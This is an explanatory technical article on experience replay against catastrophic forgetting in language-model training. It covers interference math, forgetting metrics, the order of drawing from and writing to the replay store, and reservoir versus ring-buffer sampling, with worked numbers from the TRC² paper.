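# Experience replay against catastrophic forgetting when language models are trained on successive domains

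## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what is replay?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities when it is trained on new data. For example, a language model trained mostly on English and then for a long stretch on French alone gets better at French and worse at English. This happens because training on French changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn its input into predictions, and its good English predictions depended on those same numbers.

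Developers could avoid catastrophic forgetting by retraining from scratch on the old and new text together, but that means repeating all of pretraining. Experience replay, usually shortened to replay, takes less compute. Developers keep earlier text in a replay store, cut into chunks of fixed length, and train on some of those chunks alongside the new text. The store might be a reservoir, which holds a random sample of all the text so far, or a ring buffer, which holds only the latest chunks.

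### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chunk is a run of consecutive tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all N positions in the training text:

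$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n \mid \text{the tokens before } x_n \text{ in its chunk})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.05 would have a loss of about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 20, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Because of the exponential, a modest increase in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 raises perplexity from 20 to 27.

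To lower the loss, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. It then moves the parameters a small step opposite to the gradient. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

### Why the order of the text matters

A domain is a body of text with its own statistics, such as a language or a subject. If a model trains on batches from a shuffled, equal mixture of two domains, A and B, each step follows, on average, the mean of their gradients, g_A and g_B. Training settles only where these gradients vanish or cancel. If the model instead trains on A first and then on B, the second stage follows only g_B. The loss on A may still fall during this stage if the domains have a lot in common, or it may rise. Because g_A is not part of the update, neither change affects training.

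The size of this side effect follows from a first-order approximation, which Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, write out for any update. For a small plain gradient step on B it comes to

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \; g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative one interference. They point out that the relation is symmetric, so if learning B damages A at some setting of the parameters, learning A there would damage B. The approximation ignores terms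 of order η². Optimizers such as AdamW, common in language-model training, also rescale the gradient, so strictly one should take the dot product of g_A with the update the optimizer applies.

An invented example with a single parameter θ shows the mechanism. Let the loss on A be θ²/2, lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on B be (θ − 4)²/2, lowest at θ = 4. After training on A, θ is 0 and g_A is zero, so the first step on B barely raises the loss on A. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.4 and the loss on A goes from 0 to 0.08. At θ = 0.4, g_A is 0.4 and g_B is −3.6, so their product is −1.44, and the next step raises the loss on A by about 0.21. (The formula predicts 0.14 because it neglects the second-order term.) Training on B alone ends at θ = 4, with a loss of 8 on A and 0 on B. Training on the shuffled mixture ends at θ = 2, with a loss of 2 on each.

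Replay puts g_A back into the update. If a fraction α of the training tokens comes from domain A, then

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,[(1-\alpha)\, g_A \cdot g_B + \alpha\, |g_A|^2]$$

and the last term always pushes the loss on A down. It is tiny just after training on A, when g_A is close to zero, and it grows as the model drifts off. So replay does little to prevent the first bit of forgetting and resists more strongly as forgetting builds up. With α = 0.25 the toy model settles at θ = 3, with losses of 4.5 on A and 0.5 on B. That is a poor bargain for A, but one parameter cannot serve both domains. A network with millions of parameters often can, depending on how much spare capacity it has.

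All of this assumes that the stored chunks give a fair estimate of g_A. According to Riemer and colleagues, the more closely the store resembles the mixture of everything seen so far, the more closely replay approximates training on that fixed mixture.

The order of training examples alone can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a small network on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with 1,000 examples and the digits rotated by a different fixed angle. After one pass over the data, the network's average accuracy across the versions was 83% when all the examples were shuffled together and 53% when it saw the versions one after another. With five passes, shuffled accuracy rose to 89%, but sequential accuracy fell to 43%. Language models behave similarly on small tasks. In *Forgetting in Language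 Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with two million parameters on addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and addition modulo 1,000 in turn, all written as short strings of tokens. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time a new one was introduced.

### Where the ideas came from

The problem is older than these language models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, described it in the small neural networks that psychologists then used as models of human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts their best-known experiment. A network learned the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got them all right. Then it trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five training trials, correct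 answers on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by 15 trials there were none. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found in 1959. This contrast is why the word "catastrophic" stuck. Ratcliff (1990) got similar results with networks of several types and sizes.

Those early figures look harsher than they might have because an answer counted as remembered only if every output came within 0.5 of its target, so a network could be nearly right and score zero. According to French, Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks which seemed to have lost everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, though later work showed that some forgetting was deeper. McRae and Hetherington also found that if a network was first trained on a random sample from a domain with a lot of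 regular structure, catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning in that domain. Pretraining on a broad corpus looks a lot like that first step, which may be part of why large language models tend to get worse on old text rather than collapse, although the toy tasks of Marek and colleagues show that collapse is still possible.

French attributes catastrophic forgetting to shared weights, which also let a network generalize. The wider problem of keeping performance on earlier material (stability) while gaining performance on new material (plasticity) is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, and papers on continual learning usually cite Carpenter and Grossberg (1987) for it. Carpenter and Grossberg's networks assign an input that matches nothing familiar to a fresh unit, where it cannot overwrite much. Replay instead leaves the weights shared and repeatedly corrects them.

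The term "experience replay" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, used replay to speed up learning, not to prevent forgetting. The standard algorithms used each experience (a situation, an action, the resulting situation and the reward) once and then discarded it. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others are hard to get, so Lin's programs stored recent experiences and presented them again. Lin noted that the laws of the environment must not change, or at least not quickly, because old experiences could then become irrelevant or harmful.

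That condition mostly allows replay across successive domains, even though the data change by design. When training moves from English to French, the English chunks are still good samples of English; only the supply of text has changed. Old news and outdated documentation are exceptions, because replaying them would preserve predictions that are no longer wanted. Robins (1995) applied replay to forgetting under the name rehearsal, retraining a network on some of the old items along with the new ones. Today's replay for language models is the same procedure with chunks of text as the items.

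### Measuring forgetting

Saying that a model has forgotten something requires a reference point, and papers choose different ones. Write L(i, j) for the loss on held-out text from domain j after the model has finished training stage i. An invented model trains on domains A, B and C in that order:

| After training on | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | – | – |
| B | 2.5 | 2.4 | – |
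| C | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The plainest measure compares the end of training, after the last stage T, with the moment just after the model learned the domain:

$$F_j = L(T, j) - L(j, j)$$

For A this is 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4, for B it is 0.3, and the mean is 0.35. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer for accuracy as the final score minus the score just after learning, averaged over all tasks but the last. In terms of loss, it is the mean of L(j, j) − L(T, j), so here it is the negative of the mean above, −0.35. A positive value would mean that later training had helped on earlier tasks.

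In the table the loss on A fell from 2.6 to 2.5 while the model trained on B. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, argue that a measure of forgetting should count from such a high point, and so they compare with the best past score:

$$F^{*}_j = L(T, j) - \min_{i<T} L(i, j)$$

Forgetting of A is now 0.5 and the mean is 0.40, for the same model and training run. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) apply this version to loss in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. Their printed formula reverses the subtraction, but their text describes forgetting as an increase in loss, and they treat lower scores as better. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) count from the score just after each task but take the worst drop at any later stage, so a skill that dips and then recovers still counts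 as forgotten. Readers have to check how each paper defines forgetting before comparing numbers.

Low forgetting is easy to get from a model that refuses to learn anything new, so plasticity needs its own measure. Abbes and colleagues use learned loss, the average loss on each domain directly after training on it:

$$L_{\text{learned}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} L(j, j)$$

In the example this is (2.6 + 2.4 + 2.3)/3, or about 2.43. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) uses the equivalent measure for accuracy and calls it average learning accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues subtract the model's score on a new task from that of a reference model trained on all the data at once, and call the difference intransigence. Unlike learned loss alone, intransigence can distinguish a model that learned badly from a domain that is hard to predict, but it requires training the reference model.

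For stability, Abbes and colleagues use retained loss, the average over all domains at the end of training:

$$L_{\text{retained}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} L(T, j)$$

Retained loss here is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3)/3, or about 2.67. It equals learned loss plus (T − 1)/T times the mean forgetting since each domain's own stage, here 2.43 + (2/3) × 0.35 ≈ 2.67. The name is a little misleading, because a high value may come from forgetting or from never having learned the domains well. Readers need the learned loss printed next to it to tell which.

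### Three kinds of training

Replay experiments on language models use quite different settings, so a replay share (the fraction of training tokens that come from the store) that is enough in one may be far from the right amount in another.

Fine-tuning on a small corpus adapts a pretrained model to a narrower purpose. Marek and colleagues, for instance, pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it with several passes over 10 million tokens of mathematics. The web text was 3,000 times the size of the mathematics corpus, so even 1% of it would be 30 times as much text as the mathematics.

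Continual pretraining continues ordinary next-token training at roughly the original scale. Abbes and colleagues, who trained on 100 billion tokens in each language, distinguish it from fine-tuning because the risk of forgetting grows with the number of steps on the new text. Replay also adds a lot of computation at this scale, since each percentage point of replay requires at least another billion tokens of training per stage.

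In their main runs, Abbes and colleagues trained models on English, then French, then German. A longer run added Arabic and Japanese. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on 11 datasets one after another. They score most of these tasks by whether the answer matches exactly, so their results are in points of accuracy and cannot be converted into losses.

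*Online Continual Learning* (Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues, 2025) uses the term domain-incremental learning for cases where the inputs change but the task and its possible outputs stay the same. Training a language model on a new language or subject fits this definition, because the model's possible outputs are always the tokens of one vocabulary. Many experiments on image classifiers are instead class-incremental, with new categories arriving at each stage, and their results carry over to text less directly.

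As the sequence of domains gets longer, a fixed replay share is also divided among more of them. If 25% of training tokens are replayed, a single earlier domain gets the full 25%, while four earlier domains get about 6% each if the draw is even. Of those four, the oldest has been followed by the most training.

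## How does a training step with replay work, and why does the draw come before the write?

A training step with replay is an ordinary training step with something added at each end. At the start, the training program copies a few random chunks out of the replay store. At the end, it cuts the new batch into chunks and writes them to the store. The copied chunks stay in the store and can come up again later. In pseudocode, with both a ring buffer and a reservoir:

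```
for each new batch:

    # draw
    old = random chunks from ring + random chunks from reservoir

    # train
    loss_new = average next-token loss on batch
    loss_old = average next-token loss on old
    loss     = loss_new + w * loss_old
    compute the gradient of loss and update the weights

    # write
    for each chunk in cut(batch, chunk_length):
        ring[next_slot] = chunk
        next_slot = (next_slot + 1) mod ring_size

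        if seen < reservoir_size:
            reservoir[seen] = chunk
        else:
            r = random whole number from 0 to seen
            if r < reservoir_size:
                reservoir[r] = chunk
        seen = seen + 1
```

On the first step there is nothing to draw, so the model trains on the batch alone. In the ring buffer, `next_slot` returns to zero after the last slot, and from then on each new chunk overwrites the oldest one. The reservoir takes every chunk until it is full. After that it accepts new chunks less and less often, so its sample isn't biased towards recent text. The number w sets how much the old text counts.

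The write has to come after the draw, but it can come before or after the weight update, because the stores hold plain tokens, which don't depend on the weights.

### The settings in TRC²

*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) gives enough detail to follow one such step with real numbers. The paper's model, TRC², adds components named after brain regions to a language model. It trains on web pages (C4), then Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), then school math problems with solutions (GSM8K), and it forgot less than the other models Khadangi trained on the same sequence.

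Each GPU processes eight sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. The program cuts every sequence into eight chunks of 128 tokens, so a batch yields 64 chunks. The ring buffer holds 2,048 chunks and the reservoir 16,384. Together they hold about 2.4 million tokens, which would take less than 10 megabytes at four bytes per token. The whole run trains on 2.9 billion tokens.

By default, the program draws four old chunks per batch, two from each store, and gives their loss a weight of 0.05. A controller can raise the weight to 0.15 and the number of chunks to six when the model starts to forget. Four chunks total 512 tokens, compared with 8,192 tokens of new text, so replay adds about 6% to the tokens the model processes. It adds slightly less to the computation because the replayed sequences are short, and the computation for attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones)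 grows with the square of the sequence length.

The replayed chunks in TRC² are too short to give the model practice at using long context on old text. The last prediction in a chunk has only 127 tokens of context before it, whereas about seven-eighths of the predictions in a 1,024-token sequence have more. If a Wikipedia article names a person in its opening lines and refers back to them 500 tokens later, the model has to use that distant mention to predict well. So even with plenty of replay, the model could keep its vocabulary and grammar for an old domain and still get worse at using long context there. Perplexity on old text would reflect some of this decline, but combined with other changes in performance, and Khadangi doesn't test for it separately.

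Cutting every 128 tokens also means that seven of every eight chunks start partway through a sequence, often mid-sentence, so the model has to predict their first few tokens with almost no context. The loss on replayed chunks is therefore likely to be higher than the loss on the same text in its original sequence, and that gap would not be a sign of forgetting. Storing whole 1,024-token sequences would fix both problems. But the replayed text would be less varied, because the same storage would hold an eighth as many separate pieces, and a replay batch of 512 tokens couldn't hold even one of them.

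### Replay share and loss weight

TRC² computes a separate loss for the old text and adds it with a weight. Abbes and colleagues instead fill a fixed fraction α of every batch with old text and average the loss over the whole batch. They reserve the remaining 1 − α for new text because the simpler method they first consider, putting all new text in the store and drawing every batch from there, would make the model learn new text very slowly. That method would eventually give the right mixture, but the chance of training on any particular new item shrinks as the store grows.

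One can convert between the two methods. Averaging over a mixed batch in which a share α is old text gives, in expectation,

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{old}}$$

and the weighted sum can be rewritten in the same form:

$$L_{\text{new}} + w\,L_{\text{old}} = (1+w)\left[\frac{1}{1+w}\,L_{\text{new}} + \frac{w}{1+w}\,L_{\text{old}}\right]$$

So a loss weight w pulls the model towards old text as strongly, relative to new text, as a replay share of

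$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1+w}, \qquad \text{or the other way round,} \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The factor 1 + w makes the whole gradient larger. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + w. AdamW, which Khadangi and Abbes et al. both use, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor has almost no effect.

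Compute follows from the share. To get through N tokens of new text when a share α of training tokens is old, the model has to process N/(1 − α) tokens in total. Abbes and colleagues give the resulting cost as 1.33 times the computation per new token at 25% replay and 2 times at 50%. If every token counts equally in the loss, this multiple is the same as 1 + w:

| Replay share α | Equivalent loss weight w | Compute per new token |
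|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.05 | 1.05× |
| 13% | 0.15 | 1.15× |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.33× |
| 50% | 1 | 2× |

With a separate loss, though, the weight of replay and its compute can vary separately, because one can change how much each old token counts without adding more of them. At its default settings, TRC² has a token share of 5.9% (512 of 8,704 tokens) and a loss weight equivalent to a 4.8% share, so a replayed token counts about 0.8 times as much as a new one. With six chunks and a weight of 0.15, the token share is 8.6% and the equivalent share is 13%, so a replayed token counts about 1.6 times as much as a new one.

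In the expected gradient, a weight of 0.33 on just four chunks would give old text the same pull as 25% replay, for 6% extra computation. However, four short chunks are a noisy sample of everything the model has learned so far, and the weight multiplies the noise along with the signal. TRC² reduces this noise by averaging the gradients from 16 such replay batches in each weight update, 64 old chunks in all, but a mixed batch with a 25% share would contain several times as much old text. Khadangi doesn't compare the two methods at equal strength, so it isn't clear how much of the saving in computation would remain.

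The 1/(1 − α) rule gives the increase in arithmetic, which doesn't always match the increase in training time. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on batches of ten new images and ten old ones, a replay share of 50%, and describe the overhead as negligible on modern GPUs. A batch of ten small images leaves most of a GPU idle, so ten more add almost no time. Language-model pretraining normally keeps its GPUs busy, so doubling the tokens nearly doubles the training time.

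### What goes wrong if the write comes first

If the program wrote the new batch to the store before drawing from it, some of the "old" chunks it drew could come from the batch the model is already training on. That text would count twice in one step, and that part of the replay would not help the model retain earlier text.

In the extreme case where a ring buffer holds only 64 chunks and each batch brings 64, writing before drawing would replace the entire buffer with the current batch, leaving no earlier data to replay. The loss would be roughly L_new + w L_new, and the only effect of replay would be a slightly higher learning rate.

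For larger stores the size of the leak depends on the kind of store. Let b be the number of chunks per batch, K the number of slots in the ring buffer, and n the number of chunks seen so far, including the current batch. After the write, a full ring buffer always contains exactly b current chunks, and a reservoir contains them in the same proportion as they make up of everything seen. The chance that a random draw is a current chunk is therefore

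$$\text{ring buffer: } \frac{b}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{reservoir: } \frac{b}{n}$$

The formula for the reservoir's leak doesn't include the reservoir's size. The leak shrinks as training goes on, while the ring buffer's leak stays constant.

If each GPU in TRC² keeps its own stores, writing before drawing would make 3.1% of draws from the ring buffer (64/2,048) return a chunk from the current batch. At the end of the first stage, a GPU has seen 2.56 million chunks, so the same would happen in one reservoir draw in 40,000. In the second stage, each GPU processes 40,000 batches and draws two chunks from each store every time. It would therefore replay a chunk from the current batch about 2,500 times through the ring buffer, but only once or twice through the reservoir.

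Replaying examples from the current batch also matters less with a reservoir, because the reservoir is meant to represent everything seen so far, and the current batch is a tiny part of that. In a ring buffer, the newest text takes up much more than its share of all the text seen.

Even so, drawing first gives limited protection, because a chunk can be old without coming from an earlier domain. The TRC² ring buffer holds the last 32 batches, so once the model is 32 batches into Wikipedia, every chunk in the buffer comes from Wikipedia, whether the program draws or writes first. The leaked 3.1% would only displace other Wikipedia chunks from a few batches earlier. Drawing first still helps slightly, because a chunk replayed after the weights have changed gives the model a fresh correction, whereas a chunk repeated within the same step mostly enlarges a gradient the model is already getting.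 But nearly all the protection for the web text comes from the reservoir.

Both sides of this are easier to see with a very small store. In one experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues, the store had 85 slots, one for each image class the model would learn, and each new task brought five classes. During the second task, a store with a ring buffer for each class would have ten occupied slots, five for each task. A random batch of ten images includes, on average, about 4.5 of the task's five classes. Writing first would fill about 4.5 of the ten slots with images from the current batch, so nearly half the replay would be duplicates. Drawing first, as Chaudhry and colleagues do, avoids these duplicates, but the second task still occupies five of the ten slots with images from its own earlier batches.

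To replay only earlier domains, the program has to exclude the current one from the draw. Abbes and colleagues describe their on-disk store as holding examples from previous tasks. If the program adds a domain to the store only after that domain's training stage ends, the order of draw and write within a step doesn't matter. This requires knowing where one domain ends and the next begins, which is easy when the developers choose the corpora but much harder when a model trains on whatever text arrives.

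### Gradient accumulation

So far one batch has meant one weight update, but training large models usually takes bigger batches than a GPU can hold in memory. With gradient accumulation, each GPU processes several micro-batches in turn, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights only after the last one. TRC² uses four micro-batches of eight sequences on each of four GPUs, so each update uses 128 sequences, or 131,072 tokens.

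This complicates replay-before-write, because "the current batch" could now mean one micro-batch or all four that are processed before the weights change. Khadangi writes that replay "never uses the same batch being optimized," which is true for a single micro-batch. But Khadangi also specifies that TRC² writes to its replay stores during each training forward pass (the computation of predictions and loss), and four of these happen before the weights change. By the time TRC² draws old chunks for the second micro-batch, the first one's 64 chunks are already in the ring buffer.

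If every micro-batch draws its own replay and each GPU has its own stores, the share of ring-buffer draws that come from the same update is zero for the first micro-batch, 3.1% for the second, 6.3% for the third and 9.4% for the fourth, an average of 4.7%. Writing before drawing in each micro-batch would raise the average to 7.8%, so under these assumptions drawing first removes less than half of the leak.

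TRC² handles its retrieval memory more strictly than its replay stores. This memory holds vectors the model computed while reading earlier text, which it looks up during the forward pass to make predictions. If the model could store and retrieve vectors from the same sequence in a single pass, a vector computed at a later token could help predict an earlier one. To prevent this, TRC² queues new vectors and commits them to the memory only at the end of the accumulation cycle, just before the weight update. Khadangi tested the queue on a small version of the model with 8.5 million parameters and found that queued vectors had no effect on predictions until they were committed. The checks on the replay stores covered only whether training adds chunks to them and evaluation leaves them unchanged.

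The replay stores could use the same kind of queue:

```
for each weight update:
    pending = empty list
    for each micro-batch:
        old = random chunks from ring + random chunks from reservoir
        add the gradient of (loss_new + w * loss_old) to the running total
        append the micro-batch to pending
    update the weights
    cut everything in pending into chunks and write them to both stores
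```

The queue would hold 256 chunks per GPU, about 130 kilobytes, so there is little reason not to use it. But the benefit is small at these settings, because each GPU draws eight chunks from its ring buffer per update, and on average only 0.4 of them come from that same update.

The number of stores matters more. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Biologically Grounded Sparse Routing*, on the TRC² project page, describes replay only as "sampled only from past stored chunks" and doesn't specify whether each GPU has its own ring buffer and reservoir. If each does, each ring buffer covers that GPU's last eight updates. If the four GPUs share one ring buffer of 2,048 chunks, they add 1,024 chunks to it per update, so it covers only the last two. On average, 19% of the draws from it would then be chunks stored during the same update, even if every micro-batch draws before it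 writes.

Another possibility is that the replay store is a PyTorch buffer, a stored value that training doesn't adjust. In its standard multi-GPU setup, PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, by default copies the first GPU's buffers to all the others at the start of each forward pass. The store would then keep only the first GPU's text, and text from the other three would never be replayed. Only the code can show which of these possibilities applies to TRC². The choice is worth making deliberately when building a replay store for several GPUs, because the same reported sizes can describe quite different amounts of stored text.

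### Other algorithms and the newest item

Drawing before writing is common when replay is used to prevent forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues draw old images, train on them together with the new ones in a single update, and then write the new ones to memory. Riemer and colleagues do the same with single examples and a reservoir. They also include the current example in every training batch, because the reservoir may well not keep it. If N examples have gone by and the reservoir has M slots, the newest one gets in with probability M/N. This soon becomes small, so the model can learn from most examples only at the step when they arrive.

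Their main method, meta-experience replay, takes this further. For each new example, it draws several batches from the reservoir, adds the new example to each, and trains on them one after another. It then moves the weights only part of the way from their starting values to their final ones, which favors updates that the different examples have in common. It offers the new example to the reservoir only after these steps. Riemer and colleagues repeat the new example within a step on purpose, to keep the model from neglecting it, so repetition isn't harmful in itself. But writing first would make the amount of repetition depend on the sizes of the batch and the store instead of on a deliberate choice.

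Reinforcement learning usually does things the other way round. As Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, lay out the standard algorithm, the program stores the latest experience first and then draws a training batch from the store. The latest experience has no reserved place in that batch, so the program can learn from it only if the draw happens to pick it. If the program draws one experience per step from a full store of m, the probability of picking a particular new one within k steps is

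$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{k}$$

With a store of a million, a common size at the time, that is less than 10% after 100,000 steps. The delay matters more in reinforcement learning than in language modeling, where the text corpus stays the same however well the model is doing. In reinforcement learning, a program that learns late from a rare, important experience keeps acting badly in the meantime, and so collects worse data.

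Zhang and Sutton's remedy, combined experience replay, always puts the newest experience in the batch. For each batch of ten, the program drew nine experiences from the store and added the latest. In a simple grid maze, with the learned values kept in a lookup table, ordinary replay learned more slowly as the store grew from 100 to 100,000 experiences, while combined replay learned at about the same speed with every size. With a small neural network on a simulated moon landing, ordinary replay failed with the largest stores and combined replay did better. On the video game Pong, combined replay made little difference. Zhang and Sutton call their method only a workaround for a store of the wrong size.

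Zhang and Sutton's method always trains on the newest item, while replay-before-write keeps that item out of the draw. The two are compatible because a language model with replay already trains on the whole new batch. Zhang and Sutton's algorithm stores the newest experience before drawing the other nine, so the newest could occasionally appear twice. With a store of a million this hardly ever happens, because a draw rarely picks any particular item. The leak in a large reservoir is harmless for the same reason.

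None of these papers tests the order. Zhang and Sutton compared including the newest item with leaving it to chance, but they always stored it before drawing. In one test, Khadangi removed TRC²'s retrieval memory and replay together, which can't show the effect of order within replay. The argument for drawing first rests on the arithmetic above. It is strong for small ring buffers, where a batch can fill much of the store, but the order should make almost no difference for a large reservoir.

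## What does a reservoir keep that a ring buffer loses?

A reservoir keeps some text from every part of training, including the earliest. Because its size is fixed, it must leave out nearly all of the recent text that a ring buffer would hold. Both use a constant amount of memory, although Bidaki and colleagues recommend ring buffers where that is required, so the choice between them depends only on which chunks one wants to replay.

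N is the number of slots in a store, and n is the number of chunks that have arrived so far.

### The reservoir algorithm

Vitter's *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985) describes the method as Algorithm R and credits it to Alan Waterman. It draws a random sample from a magnetic tape in one pass, without knowing how many records the tape holds. The write step in the replay pseudocode uses the same rule. Once the first N chunks have filled the slots, the program picks a random whole number from 0 to n for chunk number n + 1 and stores the chunk only if a slot has that number.

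After n chunks, the reservoir holds each of them with probability N/n. The proof is by induction. When n = N, every chunk is in the store, and N/N = 1. Now suppose the claim is true after n chunks. The next chunk gets in if the random number is one of the N lowest out of n + 1 possibilities, which has probability N/(n + 1). An older chunk has to be in the store already, with probability N/n, and the random number must not point at its slot, which has probability n/(n + 1). Its chance is therefore

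$$\frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{N}{n+1}$$

which is the same as the new chunk's. With two slots, for example, chunk 1 is certain to be in the store after two chunks, has a 2/3 chance after three and a 1/2 chance after four, and at each point the other chunks have the same chance.

Giving every chunk an equal chance of being stored doesn't guarantee a mix of domains. A store that always held N neighboring chunks, starting at a random point in the stream and wrapping round at the end, would include each chunk with probability N/n but would usually contain a single domain. Vitter's stronger requirement is that every possible set of N chunks be equally likely. The reservoir meets it, by a similar induction. Suppose that after n chunks every set has probability q. The store ends up with a given set that lacks the newest chunk if it already held that set and rejected the newcomer, which has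 probability q(n + 1 − N)/(n + 1). It ends up with a given set that includes the newest chunk if it held the rest of the set plus one other old chunk, and the newcomer replaced that chunk. There are n + 1 − N candidates for the replaced chunk, and the random number picks its slot with probability 1/(n + 1), so the total is again q(n + 1 − N)/(n + 1).

Most of Vitter's paper describes a faster algorithm, which calculates how many records to skip before the next one enters the reservoir. The extra speed matters little for replay, since picking one random number per chunk takes almost no time compared with training on the chunk.

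### Ring buffers, random overwriting and reservoirs

A ring buffer with room for N chunks keeps each chunk until N more have arrived, then overwrites it.

There is also a rule halfway between the two, in which every new chunk overwrites a slot chosen at random. Each arrival then has a 1/N chance of hitting any particular old chunk, so the chance that the chunk survives to age a is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{a}\approx e^{-a/N}$$

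For a stream 100 times as long as the store, the three rules give these chances of still holding a chunk:

| Age of the chunk | Ring buffer | Random overwriting | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 100% | 61% | 1% |
| N | 0 | 37% | 1% |
| 3 N | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 N | 0 | 0.005% | 1% |
| 99 N | 0 | practically 0 | 1% |

Osborne, Lall and Van Durme (2014), in *Exponential Reservoir Sampling for Streaming Language Models*, derive one formula that covers both of the random rules. If the store accepts chunk number t with probability p_t and puts it in a random slot, then the chance that it still holds chunk i after n chunks is

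$$p_i\prod_{t=i+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{p_t}{N}\right)$$

Setting p_t, the probability of accepting chunk t, to 1 gives random overwriting. Setting it to N/t gives a reservoir, and the factors in a chunk's probability of staying in the buffer then cancel to leave N/n. A reservoir therefore differs from random overwriting only in that it becomes steadily less likely to accept new chunks.

Reservoir sampling is easy to confuse with other ways of overwriting a buffer. Aggarwal (2006), in *On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution*, proved that random overwriting gives exponential decay, but the slides for that work call random overwriting the "simple reservoir sampling algorithm". *Cold Start Streaming Learning for Deep Networks* (2022) treats random eviction and reservoir sampling as different methods, but the condition in its printed reservoir rule is always true, so every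 new example would be stored. Presumably the condition should have compared the random number with the buffer size. The code documentation of Ray, a library for distributed machine learning, describes the capacity of its reservoir sampling class as the size of a "FIFO buffer" (first in, first out), which is a ring buffer.

Mistaking random overwriting for reservoir sampling would make replay lose old text. The reservoir in TRC² has 16,384 slots, and each training step (one weight update) brings 1,024 chunks. If the program instead wrote every new chunk to a random slot, the store would hold only about 32 chunks of all earlier text 100 steps into a new domain, and probably none after 200. The program would still run, so the only symptom would be forgetting. A quick test is to feed the store the numbers 1 to n in place of chunks and average the numbers it holds. The average should be near n/2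 for a reservoir and near n − N for random overwriting, where N is the number of slots.

Some sampling methods deliberately favor recent data. Aggarwal notes that if a stream has been running for a year, only about 0.01% of a uniform sample comes from the last hour, which is useless for questions about that hour. Osborne and colleagues found that language models tested on the next day's tweets did better with a sample biased towards recent tweets than with a uniform one. *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2019) also favors recent data but keeps some old data for robustness. In all three cases the goal is to do well on current data. When replay is used against forgetting, the model is already training on current data, so the store is there to supply older data.

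Reinforcement learning typically uses first-in-first-out buffers because experience gathered by an older version of the program counts as outdated, as Abbes and colleagues note in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. Reservoirs are more common in supervised continual learning, where the model doesn't influence the data.

### What the two stores contain in TRC²

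Khadangi gives the C4 and WikiText-103 stages of TRC² 10,000 steps each and the GSM8K stage 2,000, for a total of 22.5 million chunks, or 2.88 billion tokens. The reservoir holds 2.1 million tokens, or one chunk in 1,375.

Since every chunk is equally likely to be in the reservoir, the expected share of each domain is simply its share of the steps so far:

| Training step | Reservoir: C4 | Reservoir: WikiText-103 | Reservoir: GSM8K | Ring buffer |
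|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,100 (100 steps into WikiText-103) | 99.0% | 1.0% | – | all WikiText-103 |
| 20,000 (end of WikiText-103) | 50% | 50% | – | all WikiText-103 |
| 20,100 (100 steps into GSM8K) | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% | all GSM8K |
| 22,000 (end of training) | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% | all GSM8K |

At the end, the reservoir holds about 7,450 chunks each of C4 and WikiText-103 and 1,490 of GSM8K. These counts vary little by chance, with a standard deviation of about 37 chunks for GSM8K.

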